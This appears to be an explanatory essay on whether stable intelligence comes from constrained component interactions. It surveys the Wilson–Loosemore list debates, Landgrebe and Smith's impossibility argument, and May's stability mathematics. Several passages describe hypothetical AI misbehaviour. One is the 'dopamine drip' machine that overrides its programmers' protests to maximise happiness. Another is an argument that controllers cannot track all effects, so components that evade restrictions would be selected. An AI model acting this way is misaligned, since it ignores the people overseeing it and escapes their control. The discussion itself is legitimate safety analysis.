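# Is intelligence stable because its components are constrained in how they interact?

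## What the two sides claim, and what "stable" can mean

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as, roughly, the capacity to acquire skills and use them in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. This definition fits both people and the machines that researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Anything that meets it seems to need a very large number of interacting parts. In many systems of that size, a small disturbance in one part spreads and grows. Yet people mostly go on thinking sensibly through tiredness, noise, ageing and minor injury. Researchers have argued since at least 2005 about whether an engineered intelligence could be as steady, and whether limiting how its parts interact is the way to achieve this.

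One side holds that designers can build a stable system from complicated parts if they restrict how the parts interact. The other side holds that when many parts interact and adapt, nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts, so a designer who has checked every part and every connection still does not know what the system will do or whether it will keep doing it.

A restaurant kitchen illustrates most of the terms in the argument. Each cook is a component, a part of the system that does some processing of its own, like a neuron in a brain or a layer in an artificial neural network. An interaction constraint is a rule about how one cook may affect another. Nobody ever breaks a hard constraint. For example, orders reach the grill only as written tickets, and nobody passes nuts from one station to another. A weak constraint is a preference that other preferences can outweigh.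 The grill cook wants the steak to be ready when the sauce is, but will accept different timing if enough other preferences conflict with this one. The timing of a table's food ends up roughly satisfying most such preferences. Coupling is how strongly a change in one component changes the others, and it is tight if one late sauce holds up every plate. A perturbation is a change to the parts, the inputs or the surroundings that tests whether the behaviour survives, such as a cook calling in sick or a party of thirty arriving unannounced.

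Michael Wilson, an AGI designer, summarized the first position in a post to the mailing list SL4, *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005). He argued that a designer can avoid unwanted interactions by restricting how components may interact, and that any set of rational components in a rational framework then makes a rational system. Mathematicians call such a property closed under composition, meaning that the whole has it whenever all the parts have it and are joined in the permitted way. For example, if every station in a kitchen is nut-free and the stations exchange only what they already hold, the whole kitchen is nut-free, whatever its size. Punctuality is not closed in this way, since ten punctual cooks can produce a late dinner. Wilson's claim therefore depends on whether rationality is closed under composition, and he did not have space to define rationality. He also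 admitted that it was hard to keep such a design tractable (able to run on a realistic amount of computing), and offered only his optimism that it would prove possible.

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher on the list, thought the whole approach rested on faith. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he argued that systems of many adaptive units often show regularities that no analysis can derive from the local rules. He thought a machine with sound local rules of reasoning might work well for a while and then gradually stop working. He compared the designer to someone laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where each tile seems to fit its neighbours but the pattern fails over a distance. He allowed that a complete AGI of Wilson's type might be an exception.

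Both sides favor constraints, but of different kinds. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) proposed an architecture built almost entirely from weak constraints, with elements that keep adjusting their states to satisfy large numbers of them. He expected both its goals and its thinking to tolerate noise and have no single point of failure. A later version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, concedes that nobody had yet built a full AGI this way. Evidence that weak constraints keep a system steady would support Loosemore's proposal and the general idea that constraints matter. It would do little to support Wilson's position, which calls for constraints firm enough to support a proof.

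### The modest claim and the strong one

The modest claim is that engineers can build a stable general intelligence from complex parts by constraining how they interact. One working example would prove it. Wilson's claim is of this kind. He said that his was not the only way to build an AGI, and he thought that brute force, neuroscience or luck might well produce one without such constraints. He objected that an AGI built that way would probably be hostile to human goals.

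The strong claim is that intelligence is stable *because* its components are constrained in how they interact. For this to be true, intelligence must be stable, its components must be constrained in this way, and the constraints must cause the stability. Someone can easily show the first two and then assume the third.

Whether human intelligence counts as stable depends on which behaviour one has in mind. *The Paradox of Robustness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, remarks that people often fail to pursue the goals they set themselves ten years earlier. By that measure, human intelligence is rather brittle.

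The constraint condition, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Every physical part is limited in what it can do to its neighbours. If any such limit counts, then all systems have constrained interactions, including the ones that fall apart, so constraint cannot explain why some hold together. The strong claim has content only if its defenders name the constraint before looking at the stability, and if some comparable systems lack that constraint.

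The natural test of the causal link is to loosen the constraint while keeping the parts, the task and the training the same, and see whether stability falls. Tightening the constraint should raise stability, though probably only up to a point. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, models organisms, armies and economies as stacks of layers and argues that failures resembling cancer arise when a collective binds its members too tightly. His remedy is to delegate control downwards. For example, a kitchen that forbids all talk between stations stops bad instructions from spreading, but it also stops cooks from warning each other about a fire. If Bennett is right, more constraint does not always bring more stability, and anyone making the strong claim has to specify which constraints and how much of them.

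### Stable against what?

Stability means that a specified behaviour persists under a specified kind of perturbation. Fragility means that a small perturbation of a specified kind greatly reduces a specified behaviour. If the behaviour and the kind of perturbation aren't specified, two people can disagree about whether a system is stable because they have different ones in mind.

Erica Jen of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, distinguishes stability from robustness in *Stable or Robust*. Classical stability theory asks, for example, whether a system settles back after a nudge, as a pendulum does. Robustness, in Jen's sense, is the persistence of a feature under perturbations of a qualitatively different kind. A cook's resignation is such a perturbation, because it changes what the kitchen consists of. Most of what people want from a stable intelligence is robustness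 in this sense, and a proof that small fluctuations die away does not establish it.

For intelligence, at least four kinds of perturbation need separate treatment. Internal damage removes or corrupts components. Unusual inputs leave the components intact but differ from anything they have processed before. Further learning changes the components and their connections, which complicates any theory based on constraints, because a constraint lasts only if learning preserves it. During long operation, small errors may accumulate even without a shock.

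Loosemore raised two of these when he asked Wilson whether anyone had built a complete AGI and checked that its local mechanisms stayed stable in contact with the real world and during learning. In *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, Wilson (2005) answered that neither he nor anyone else had. The question was still fair, because stability under one kind of perturbation is poor evidence of stability under another. A pocket calculator gives the same answers after years of use but fails when one vital connection breaks. A person can survive the loss of many neurons and still change a great deal in ten years.

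Long operation also shows why reliable parts may not be enough. A commenter in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, another forum thread, suggested aiming for something like a 99.99% success rate on narrow tasks for a single pass of a language model, a network that produces text. The commenter thought this could be a big part of the solution, though not all of it, and expected others to reply that everything interesting happens at larger scales. Arithmetic supports both views. If failures are independent, a chain of 10,000 passes has about a 37% chance of running without any failure at 99.99% per pass, and effectively no chance at 99%. Higher reliability per pass therefore helps a lot, but it doesn't determine what happens after the first failure, which depends on how the passes affect one another.

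*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) separates the robustness of a system's competence from the robustness of its aims, so "stable" could describe either one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of a self-driving car whose programmers know what people want from it only in ordinary traffic. If the car meets something quite different, it might recognise the problem and shut down, or it might flounder. In either case its competence has failed. It might instead pursue, with full skill, some extrapolation of the goals it received, which may serve well close to ordinary traffic and go badly wrong far from it. In that case its competence has survived, but the intended aim may not have.

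A comment under Mikulik's post proposes a way to measure a system's competence separately from its goal. The experimenter infers what goal the system seems to pursue in an unfamiliar situation, then counts the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well at that goal. A large count would suggest that the original system had kept considerable competence, whether or not its goal had changed. But behaviour alone is often not enough to identify the goal. A clumsy route across a room could be a poor attempt to reach the door or an excellent attempt to avoid the rug.

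The distinction narrows the original dispute. Wilson required only that the system's *aims* stay inside a certain region, and he accepted surprising behaviour within those bounds. Similarly, a kitchen that keeps no nuts can guarantee nut-free plates without predicting which dishes it will serve. Loosemore's point that global behaviour cannot be derived therefore does not yet show that it cannot be bounded. Aims are much harder to exclude than ingredients, however. Wilson's first reply in the *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* thread (2005) calls designing a stable, friendly motivation system a very hard problem, one that would remain even if motivation formed a separate module. The forum post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* adds a reason for the difficulty. In a mind that reflects on itself and keeps learning, the elements that continue to shape its goals must do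 something that makes them last. A limit that nothing in the mind works to maintain would presumably disappear over time.

### Other explanations of stability

Suppose an intelligence is stable in some named respect and its components do work under constraints. Something else may still be doing the work.

The simplest alternative to constraint is redundancy, which means having several copies of a part. A kitchen with three interchangeable grill cooks can lose one and keep working, even if they interfere freely with each other. Removing a part that has no copy would help distinguish the two explanations. If the kitchen was stable because it had spares, the trouble should now spread. Only the missing part's own job goes undone if the stability came from constraint.

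Degeneracy, unlike redundancy, involves parts or settings that differ in structure but can produce the same function. For example, a pastry cook can make a passable sauce despite having different tools and training from the sauce cook. The telltale sign is that removing either of two unlike parts does little harm, while removing both abolishes the function. Constraint may even interfere with degeneracy. A substitute must be able to affect whatever the missing part affected, so tighter restrictions on which parts can affect which others could make the system *less* stable.

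Feedback reduces an error after it appears, as when a head chef tastes a plate, finds it too salty and sends it back, whereas a constraint should keep the error from spreading in the first place. Cutting the corrective path and leaving everything else alone would help tell the two apart, because an error that feedback had been correcting would then stay or grow. The two are not completely separate, because feedback is itself an interaction. A correction that is too strong or too late can make a system swing, so feedback may steady a system only when some constraint limits its strength.

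Selection is a different kind of rival explanation. Perhaps the kitchens still open are steady only because the unsteady ones went bankrupt, and their rules made no difference. Someone who studied only the survivors would find constraints and stability together every time. A better test is to generate many new designs, some with the constraint and some without, and count the stable ones in each group before discarding any. If selection is responsible, we might also expect systems to resist the perturbations that past generations met but cope poorly with new ones. Jen says that a study of robustness has to include evolutionary history. Both explanations can be true, since the constraints may keep the system steady and be there because selection favoured designs that had them.

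The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offers a less familiar candidate. *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) presents thoughts, feelings and beliefs as sets of processes that persist because they keep producing one another. If one process is deleted, the others should regenerate it. If the links between them weaken, the set should decay, whereas on an account based on limited coupling, its behaviour should become calmer.

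### How small is a small change?

The definition of fragility contains the word "small", and *The Paradox of Robustness* shows that this word can be hard to apply. The post described a hard-coded agent that works out the consequences of its actions and picks the best according to its utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. The author wrote that changing one line of code would almost certainly stop the agent from working, although its values would never drift. A reader objected that every computer program is this sensitive to changes in its code. The author replied that the point concerned the parts people normally use to describe a system. People describe a neural network by its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and the network still works when these change slightly. They describe A\* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route, by its lines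 of code, and it generally stops working when those change slightly.

The reader replied that this is a fact about notation. A\* would be robust if someone wrote it by hand into a network's weights, and a trained network would stop being robust if someone wrote it out in Python, with one line for each arithmetic operation. The algorithm stays the same in each case, but the verdict changes because the language determines which changes count as small. The reader wanted a distance between algorithms that does not depend on the language. The author eventually conceded being too confused to continue, and edited the post.

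The reader seems right on the main point, though neither conversion is as clean as the exchange suggests, and nobody in it tried either one. A\* in hand-set weights might make every weight essential, so a small edit could still break it. In the Python version of the network, a stray character stops the program from running, but slightly changing a constant has the same effect as slightly changing a weight. So "a small edit" can mean very different things even within one notation. Another reader caught the same slip in the remark about values, asking, "If its utility function is not made of code, what is it made of?" The values are safe only if the edit happens to fall in some other part of the code.

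The choice of level affects what counts as the behaviour, as well as what counts as a perturbation. *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems* (2018) contrasts organisms, whose health a physician can judge by clear signs, with ecosystems, which have no agreed list of such signs. Species may come and go while the features that make an ecosystem recognisable persist, so whether it appears stable depends on which of these an observer tracks. Similarly, an intelligence's internal activity can change a good deal while its answers stay the same.

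A fair comparison between two systems therefore needs a perturbation that both can undergo. The best candidates are ones that both systems encounter in the world, such as noisy input or a change of task, weighted by how often they occur. If an experimenter can only make internal edits, one option is to match the edits by their immediate effect. The experimenter alters a part in each system until the two parts' outputs shift by the same proportion, then measures how far the shift spreads through the rest of each system.

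## Arguments from AI design: constrained parts against unpredictable interactions

In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) wrote that people who feel sure something will work but have no technical argument for it are usually wrong. He also expected an AGI's goals to evolve unpredictably unless its designer strongly constrained them. He therefore required a system that was "Bayesian from the ground up". In such a system, every belief has a probability, and the rules of probability determine how new evidence changes it.

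This requirement ruled out nearly all the powerful techniques he knew, including genetic algorithms (which breed programs by random variation and selection) and neural networks that rewire themselves, because they do not reliably obey constraints. He compared them to software that usually meets its deadlines, when he needed software that always does. At first he thought no practical design could meet the requirement. After more research he came to believe that acceptable and even superior replacements existed, though he offered this only as a personal opinion. He thought it probable that the goals of a machine with unlimited computing power could be kept within bounds. The critical question for him was whether the same could be done with realistic computing power, and he knew of nobody else working on it.

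The kitchen example shows why it matters how much memory and computation a constraint requires. Suppose a waiter tells both the grill cook and the sauce cook that a food critic may be in the dining room. Each cook becomes a little more confident of this and tells the head chef, who treats the two reports as independent and becomes nearly certain. Nobody reasoned badly from what they had heard, yet the kitchen as a whole is overconfident. A rule that every message must name its original source would fix this. It is the kind of interaction constraint Wilson wanted, but it requires everyone to remember where each belief came from, and the records grow with every message. Mathematicians have proved that some simpler kinds of stability survive when parts are joined, and researchers have designed neural networks around such proofs. Neither result shows that rationality survives within the memory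 and computing time of a real computer.

### Loosemore's complex systems problem

Loosemore's 2007 paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, starts from systems of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. He wrote that most of these systems behave chaotically, and some lock into one state as soon as they are switched on. A few show large-scale order that he thought no analysis could derive from the local rules. This "global-local disconnect" is the paper's central idea.

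Loosemore's example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rule takes two or three sentences to state, yet it produces gliders, which are small shapes that move across the grid, and guns, which emit gliders indefinitely. He thought nobody would ever find a function that takes the rule as input and outputs all of these shapes.

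He then applied this to AGI. A designer chooses the parts, how they interact and the overall architecture, and Loosemore thought this would lead to the same trouble. He allowed that a core of Bayesian rules might be perfectly predictable. But a complete AGI must also form its own concepts and connect them to things in the world, and he expected the machinery for this to introduce complexity. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, wrote that an AGI with Bayesian reasoning at both the local and the global level would be a "freak", since complex systems tend to behave very differently from their local mechanisms. He challenged his opponents to show a working system that built new abstract concepts far from its original programming without any code that might make it complex. He concluded that if the AGIs that work are complex, absolute guarantees of their friendliness are impossible,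 though other signs of friendliness might still be possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on verifying goals Wilson supported, replied with an analogy from astronomy. If planets really move in ellipses but ellipses take too much computation, an astronomer can approximate them with circles upon circles (epicycles), and will do this better by knowing about the ellipses. Bayesian probability is the ellipse and practical algorithms are the epicycles. Loosemore had used the same history against him, arguing that defenders of epicycles could have met any challenge by adding more circles, just as Yudkowsky proposed to meet any challenge by assuming infinite computing power. Neither analogy settles the question the two men needed to answer, which is whether many easily computed approximations still approximate the ideal once they are joined together.

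The Game of Life supports Loosemore's argument less than he supposed. Nobody has a general method for predicting what an arbitrary starting pattern will do, but a designer needs to understand only one pattern. Hobbyists have built logic gates and whole computers inside the game by keeping streams of gliders apart except at chosen crossing points, which is very close to Wilson's method. However, one stray live cell can wreck such a machine. Restricting interactions keeps it predictable only while nothing enters from outside, and a general intelligence has to take in information from the world.

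### Four troublesome features

In April 2008 Loosemore listed on his blog four features of components that he thought were enough to make a system impossible to understand: memory (earlier events affect present decisions), development (the component changes its character over time), identity (the result depends on which individuals interact, as well as on their types) and nonlinearity (effects are far from proportional to causes). Cooks in a kitchen have all four features. They remember yesterday's quarrels, improve with practice, work better with some colleagues than with others of equal skill, and cope with each extra order until one too many brings their station to a halt. Loosemore told his readers that they would not find any physical or engineered system with these features that anyone understood.

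Ed Porter, a member of the AGI mailing list, was sure that many AI systems had all four features and worked much as planned, although he could not think of one at first. He later proposed Google's search system. It had adapted its indexes to new information for roughly a decade, it recognised individual users, much of its decision-making was nonlinear, and it had stayed remarkably stable.

Loosemore answered that he had never denied that narrow AI, built for a limited job, could work, but claimed that nobody could *extend* such a system into an AGI that runs on its own for a lifetime. He said researchers had hidden the problem by "mollycoddling" their systems with short runs and restricted environments. Porter replied that the blog post contained no such limit, and he had a point. A later message to the list, *Richard Loosemore is at it again*, still described the post as ruling out the design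 of any system, "AGI or otherwise". Porter also complained that Loosemore's argument was only a hunch because it never stated how large a system had to be, or how much of each feature it needed, before design became hopeless. He agreed, though, that getting all the parts of a huge AGI to work together automatically might be extremely difficult.

The missing threshold is a serious weakness, and the talk of mollycoddling makes it worse, because a defender can dismiss any success by saying that somebody must have sheltered the system. But systems often are sheltered. Engineers watch a search engine all day and can reverse a bad change. Porter's example therefore shows that a system with the four features can stay stable under constant maintenance, but not how stable it would be if it had to maintain itself.

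### The last one per cent

In another message to the list, Loosemore invented a mind to show how the problem might arise. It consists of "concept-builder" units, each permanently battling the others. Most are asleep at any moment. Some have offspring, and some become obsessed with what a small cluster of other units is doing. From outside, much of this looks sensible. One unit seems to represent *chair* and another *upside-down*, and the birth of a new unit looks like two ideas combining into a third.

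An engineer might build a tidier version, with a precise meaning for each unit and precise rules for creating new ones. In Loosemore's story the tidy version fails because the original depended on its fights to work. He didn't think a real mind had to be so wild. He suggested that perhaps 99% of it is understandable and only 1% seems to serve no purpose, yet without that 1% the intelligence drops "like a stone". The engineer also cannot work backwards to the missing mechanisms, because what they look like is unrelated to what they do for the whole.

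Of Loosemore's arguments, this is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that constraint produces stability. In his story, tidying the concept-builders constrains them and destroys the behaviour the engineer wanted to protect. But the story is weak evidence. Loosemore called it a made-up illustration, said he was arguing about risks, and gave no indication that brains actually contain such a 1%. A list member named John replied with a comparison to electronics. Designers who know much theory but have little practical experience find that small deviations in their components spoil the circuit until they filter them out, so clean design matters a great deal. John suspected that some circuits work only through a lucky interplay discovered by accident, but he could not name one. He also suspected that there are other designs for a mind that evolution on Earth never reached.

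Loosemore saw three options for the engineer, who could build the tidy version and hope it works, build it and then look for the missing ingredient, or copy the human design as closely as possible and adjust the details. He preferred the third, and he wanted AI to become an experimental science of how local mechanisms relate to overall performance. He planned software that would let a non-programmer produce 100 different cognitive designs, feed them the same data and compare them, all within a week. Wilson (2005), in *Loosemore's Proposal*, doubted that anyone could invent designs so fast. He argued that a hundred designs made in a week would be either very simple or very similar, unless someone had already built all the right modules, in which case building the modules would be the hard part. He added that trial and error was not new, since Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-made heuristics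 in Eurisko, a program that also modified itself.

Loosemore put Goertzel among those who would look for the missing ingredient. In an exchange quoted by Ratcliff, another list member, Goertzel agreed that AGI systems contain a lot of complexity and that nobody could tune all their parameters from outside. He thought a well-built AGI could tune itself. But if one component tunes another, something has to tune the first, which leads to a regress. Goertzel proposed that a component could be tuned by one slightly less complex than itself, so the chain could end in something simple. He did not formally define complexity in the email, and he granted that this would not work for every system.

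Loosemore replied with a case that tuning could not fix. Suppose a designer attaches a truth value to every statement, such as 0.9 for "I like cats", and the machinery for maintaining these values stops working as the system grows. Suppose the only designs that work calculate truth values when needed from many connected symbols, instead of storing them. No adjustment of the parameters would turn the first design into the second. James Ratcliff objected that the second design would need tuning as well. It probably would, but somebody would still have to do the redesign. Goertzel's idea is quite plausible where the designer already knows what to adjust. A thermostat holds a house at 20 degrees without any model of the air currents because somebody had already decided to control temperature. In Loosemore's example, the designer chose the wrong thing to control.

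### Many weak constraints instead of one goal

In a 2014 essay, Loosemore turned these doubts into a proposal. He criticised designs that store knowledge as explicit statements and choose whichever action scores best against an explicit goal. In the title scenario, a machine told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip and ignores its programmers' protests. Loosemore argued that such a machine would contradict itself, because it would know that its reasoning was fallible and still treat its conclusion as beyond question. An error in a single goal statement can also spoil everything the machine does, because nothing else in the design counteracts it.

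His alternative was an architecture of weak constraints, which he called "swarm relaxation". He liked to cite an early model of how people read words. If a four-letter word starts with W, O and R, and its smudged last letter could be K or R, the unit for WORK gets support from the clear letters and passes support back to K. No common word supports the R. After a few rounds the network settles on K, although it has no explicit rule for doing so. In a simple mathematical version, each unit *i* has a state *sᵢ* of +1 or −1, and each pair has a weight *wᵢⱼ*, positive if the two should agree and negative if they should differ. Units change one at a time, and only when the change raises the sum of *wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* over all pairs. If influence is the same in both directions, this sum can only rise, so the network must eventually settle, though not necessarily on a sensible answer.

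Loosemore wanted motivation to work like this too. The dopamine drip might satisfy one constraint about happiness, but it would violate many others about consent, ordinary life and what the programmers meant. As evidence, he argued that about seven billion people are working swarm relaxation systems, while nobody had built a working AGI of the logical type. He was assuming that human minds run on weak constraints, which is plausible for word recognition but much less certain for motivation.

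The proposal fits his 2006 claim that guarantees are impossible for complex systems. On LessWrong he accepted that this limit applied to his own design, writing that a system of weak constraints might be far more reliable than one with a mathematical guarantee, even though nobody might ever be able to prove it. This position is coherent, since people trusted bridges before anyone could calculate the forces in them. But his earlier argument also weakens the case for his own design. If adaptive units usually fall into chaos or lock up, and nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the parts, then "many weak constraints" is no better a reason to expect stability than "Bayesian parts" was, and only trials could provide one.

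One reader on LessWrong asked whether the argument assumed that errors in the constraints are independent, and doubted that they are. Suppose 101 constraints vote on a question and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 75,000 questions. If a shared mistake makes them all wrong together on 5% of questions, the majority is wrong at least that often, however many constraints are added. Constraints that one mind learned from one body of experience could easily share mistakes. Loosemore replied that the constraints in such systems are small and extremely independent, so an inconsistent belief rarely survives. He had earlier compared them to the molecules of a gas, where the effect of a tiny group shrinks towards nothing. He also spoke of a guarantee that no disastrous special case would turn up, which is hard to reconcile with his statement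 that guarantees are unavailable. The gas comparison also assumes independence, which was the point in dispute.

The same reader worried about unfamiliar cases. Statistical learning theory can set a limit on how badly a system does on cases like those it learned from, but not on new kinds of case. The reader suggested testing whether a system kept coping through a series of changes in context, and thought it wise to prepare in case it did not.

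Another reader agreed that many weak constraints should be more robust than a few hard ones, having seen combinations of separately trained models outperform single ones. But the reader objected that a system has to fail gracefully and people also have to know that it will. As an example, the reader described how the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to find the best weight-loss diet and got one that included 500 gallons of vinegar. His wife, Anne, could laugh that off, but people could not reject a bad plan if a machine acted on it before they could check it. The reader also saw no contradiction in a machine acting on conclusions it knows to be fallible, since it may judge that trying something is better than doing nothing. That seems right, and it greatly weakens Loosemore's charge of incoherence, although the practical advantage of many constraints over one goal does not depend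 on that charge.

### Interactions that multiply

A more recent argument for fragility is that a more intelligent system needs more components, and the ways they can affect one another and their surroundings multiply faster than the components do. Ten components form 45 pairs, while twenty form 190 pairs and about a million groups of all sizes. A LessWrong commenter concluded that no controller, however intelligent, could detect, model and correct all the effects of the machinery it runs on. The commenter argued that the untracked effects would become harmful because evolution would act on them. Any variant of a component whose side effects helped it persist or spread would become more common, whether or not this served the controller's goals. The commenter offered a toy model of the growing gap between the system's effects and the controller's ability to handle them, which Anders Sandberg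 and two mathematicians were trying to formalise at AI Safety Camp, a research programme.

The commenter's correspondent had argued that a superintelligence could control for such effects, and remained unconvinced after a long exchange. The counting argument, at least, assumes that interactions are unconstrained. A thousand components that can all affect one another form 499,500 pairs, but if each can affect only four others, and every link runs both ways, there are 2,000 links. A controller also doesn't need to follow every interaction if it can monitor the few quantities that matter, as the thermostat does.

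The argument about selection is harder to dismiss. A designer can restrict the planned connections between components, but components also affect one another through shared power, heat, memory and the outside world, and selection would favour variants that get around the restrictions. This requires variants to arise, last long enough to compete and pass on their differences. Selection can do very little to a fixed program that engineers restore from a clean copy every night, but it could do much more to a large population of machines that copy and modify themselves for decades.

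### Can anyone model a mind well enough to build one?

Loosemore thought that AGI was possible by other routes. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith start from a similar premise but conclude that AGI is impossible, in much the way that a perpetual motion machine is. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. In their view, no such model is possible for any complex system, including this one.

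They define a complex system by more than the number of its parts. Such a system keeps evolving, depends on its context and exchanges energy with its surroundings. It is also non-ergodic, meaning that averages over its past cannot be used to predict what it will do next. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour engineers can predict. They classify a nuclear reactor as a logic system until it gets out of control, when it becomes a complex one. So they accept that design can keep some dangerous machinery within predictable limits, but deny that anything within those limits could be generally intelligent.

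The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport disputes nearly every step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he notes that saying we "cannot" model complex systems mathematically could mean either that nobody knows a method or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and compare it to the halting problem, where Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in their book, only evidence that present methods fail and the opinions of eminent physicists that better ones will never come.

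Rapaport also denies that AGI needs an emulation. A program may compute the same results as a person by different steps, and human abilities vary so much that the program's only have to fall within the human range. Every model leaves things out, and a mind that tried to represent everything would be too overwhelmed to act. In the published version, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he compares his opponents to people who argue that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

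Landgrebe and Smith replied that he had misread them and that they had never required a *perfect* emulation. They wrote that nobody can model even the parrot that solves a new problem while foraging, so nobody knows how to emulate it at any level of exactness. This answers the complaint about perfection but not the one about the missing proof. Their strongest technical point, that any approximation of a complex system will fail because its errors grow exponentially, is also open to objection. Errors in a weather simulation do grow like that, and within a few weeks the simulated weather bears no resemblance to the real weather, but it is still recognisably weather. Exponential error would therefore prevent anyone from predicting one person's thoughts, but it might not prevent them from building a machine that thinks sensibly.

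### Which predictions language models test

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network that responds appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes that the book came out only a few months before ChatGPT. Rapaport remarks in a footnote that ChatGPT arguably does respond in this way, although he agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that it does not understand what it produces. Landgrebe and Smith replied that nothing had changed, because ChatGPT could deal only with matters covered by its training and so remained narrow AI. The second edition (2025) keeps their core argument, but their claim about conversation was definite and looks wrong.

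More broadly, language models weaken Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers must be able to model a mind before they can build one. These models acquired a wide range of abilities from training, without a copy of the brain's design, and their makers had no theory that predicted their behavior in detail. Anyone with the weights and the input can calculate a trained model's output, which lets Landgrebe and Smith call it a logic system. But that calculation requires running the model, so it does not give the designer the advance knowledge that Landgrebe and Smith claim engineering requires.

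Loosemore's preference for staying close to the human design also holds up poorly, at least if the goal is broad ability, but his other views hold up better. Language models store their knowledge in huge numbers of weights with no obvious individual meaning, rather than in statements with truth values, and researchers found workable designs largely by trying many of them. However, the models differ from his swarm relaxation systems because most calculate each piece of text by passing signals through a fixed series of layers, rather than by letting a network of mutual constraints settle.

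The way language models learn gives Goertzel some support. The procedure that adjusts the weights is far simpler than the network it adjusts, so a simple process can tune a very complex system. But people choose the score it tunes towards and still decide when to change the architecture, which was Loosemore's objection. Wilson had allowed that brute force might produce an AGI without his constraints, and language models rely a good deal on brute force. They do not test his composition claim, because nobody built them from parts that were rational in his sense.

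Loosemore's central prediction concerned systems that learn on their own throughout a long life. Language models are a weaker test of it than they first appear. They are nonlinear, they use earlier text as a kind of memory, and their answers can depend on exactly who or what the text has mentioned. But most do not change their weights during use, so they largely lack development. A model that saves notes and reads them later does develop a little. Weights do change during training, but engineers monitor the process and can return to an earlier copy if it goes wrong. A model that kept changing its own weights for years, with no earlier copy to return to, would be a much better test.

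## Mathematics and simulation of many coupled parts

In the 1950s ecologists generally thought that complexity made a community of species more stable. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* describes one of their arguments, that stability should increase with the number of paths energy can take up a food web. Around 1970 computer experiments and then a mathematical result suggested the opposite, and they are still the clearest mathematical reason to think that large systems of interacting parts are fragile. Both concern stability in the narrow, classical sense of returning to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

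### Random links and a limit on size

Mark Gardner studied the problem at the University of Illinois under the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. For *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968), he generated random systems of two to ten parts, with each part stable on its own. The links between parts had random strengths, positive or negative, and Gardner varied the share of possible links that were missing. He took samples because checking every ten-part system would have taken his computer more than 10⁹⁴ years.

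In systems of up to six parts, the chance of stability rose fairly smoothly as the number of links fell. In ten-part systems it jumped suddenly, as Gardner and Ashby reported in *Nature* in 1970. Almost none of these systems were stable when less than about 85% of the possible links were missing, and almost all were stable when more were missing. Gardner's explanation was that only loops can make a system unstable, and more links make loops more likely. If effects never travel from a part back to itself, the first part settles, then the parts that depend on it settle, and so on, however strong the links are.

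Two years later the theoretical ecologist Robert May worked out where large systems switch from stable to unstable. His model has *n* parts. Left alone, each part returns to its balance point at rate 1, so a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size in one unit of time. Each part affects any other part with probability *C*. The strength of each effect is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (typical spread) of σ. In the ecologist Stefano Allesina's summary, the system is almost surely stable when σ√(*nC*) is below 1, and almost surely unstable when it is above 1.

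The square root comes from partial cancellation. Each part receives effects from about *nC* others. If these effects all had the same sign, their total would grow in proportion to *nC*, but their signs are random, so it grows only as √(*nC*). The typical push on a part is therefore about σ√(*nC*) times the size of the disturbance in its neighbours, while its own tendency to settle pulls it back with strength 1. Once the push exceeds the pull, at least one pattern of disturbance across the parts reinforces itself and grows. More exactly, the growth rates of these patterns are the eigenvalues of the matrix of links. In a large random system, they fill a disc of radius σ√(*nC*) around zero, and each part's own settling shifts the disc one unit to the left. The system becomes unstable when the right edge of the disc crosses zero.

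With σ = 0.1 and *C* = 0.1, the limit is about 1,000 parts, because 0.1 × √(1,000 × 0.1) = 1. If every part affects every other (*C* = 1), the limit drops to 100 parts. In both cases a part at the limit receives about 100 links, and for a given σ, stability depends on that number. A system of a million parts with the same σ would be stable if each part received only 50 links.

This further weakens the LessWrong commenter's counting argument about controllers, because a system can grow indefinitely without crossing May's threshold if the links per part stay few enough or weak enough. Gardner had guessed that the share of missing links a system needs would level off, perhaps at 90%, but May's rule implies that it keeps climbing towards 100%. Gardner's ten-part systems were stable three times in four with 83% of links missing, which leaves about 1.5 links per part. A system of 100 parts with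 the same number of links per part would be missing more than 98% of its possible links.

Ecologists have argued about May's result ever since because, as Allesina points out, many natural communities have large numbers of species and complicated webs of interaction. The natural reply is that real communities are not random. Brains and trained neural networks are not random either, so the rule does not predict that they will be unstable. May's result does show that stable parts do not guarantee a stable whole, and that random coupling destroys stability quite easily. It therefore supports both Loosemore's suspicion of systems assembled from sound parts and Wilson's view that limits on interaction can prevent instability.

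### Does grouping the parts help?

May suggested that a system would be more likely to be stable if its interactions fell into blocks. His example was a community with 12 species and 15% of the possible links. It had almost no chance of being stable when the links were spread over the whole community, but a 35% chance when they all fell inside three separate blocks of four species.

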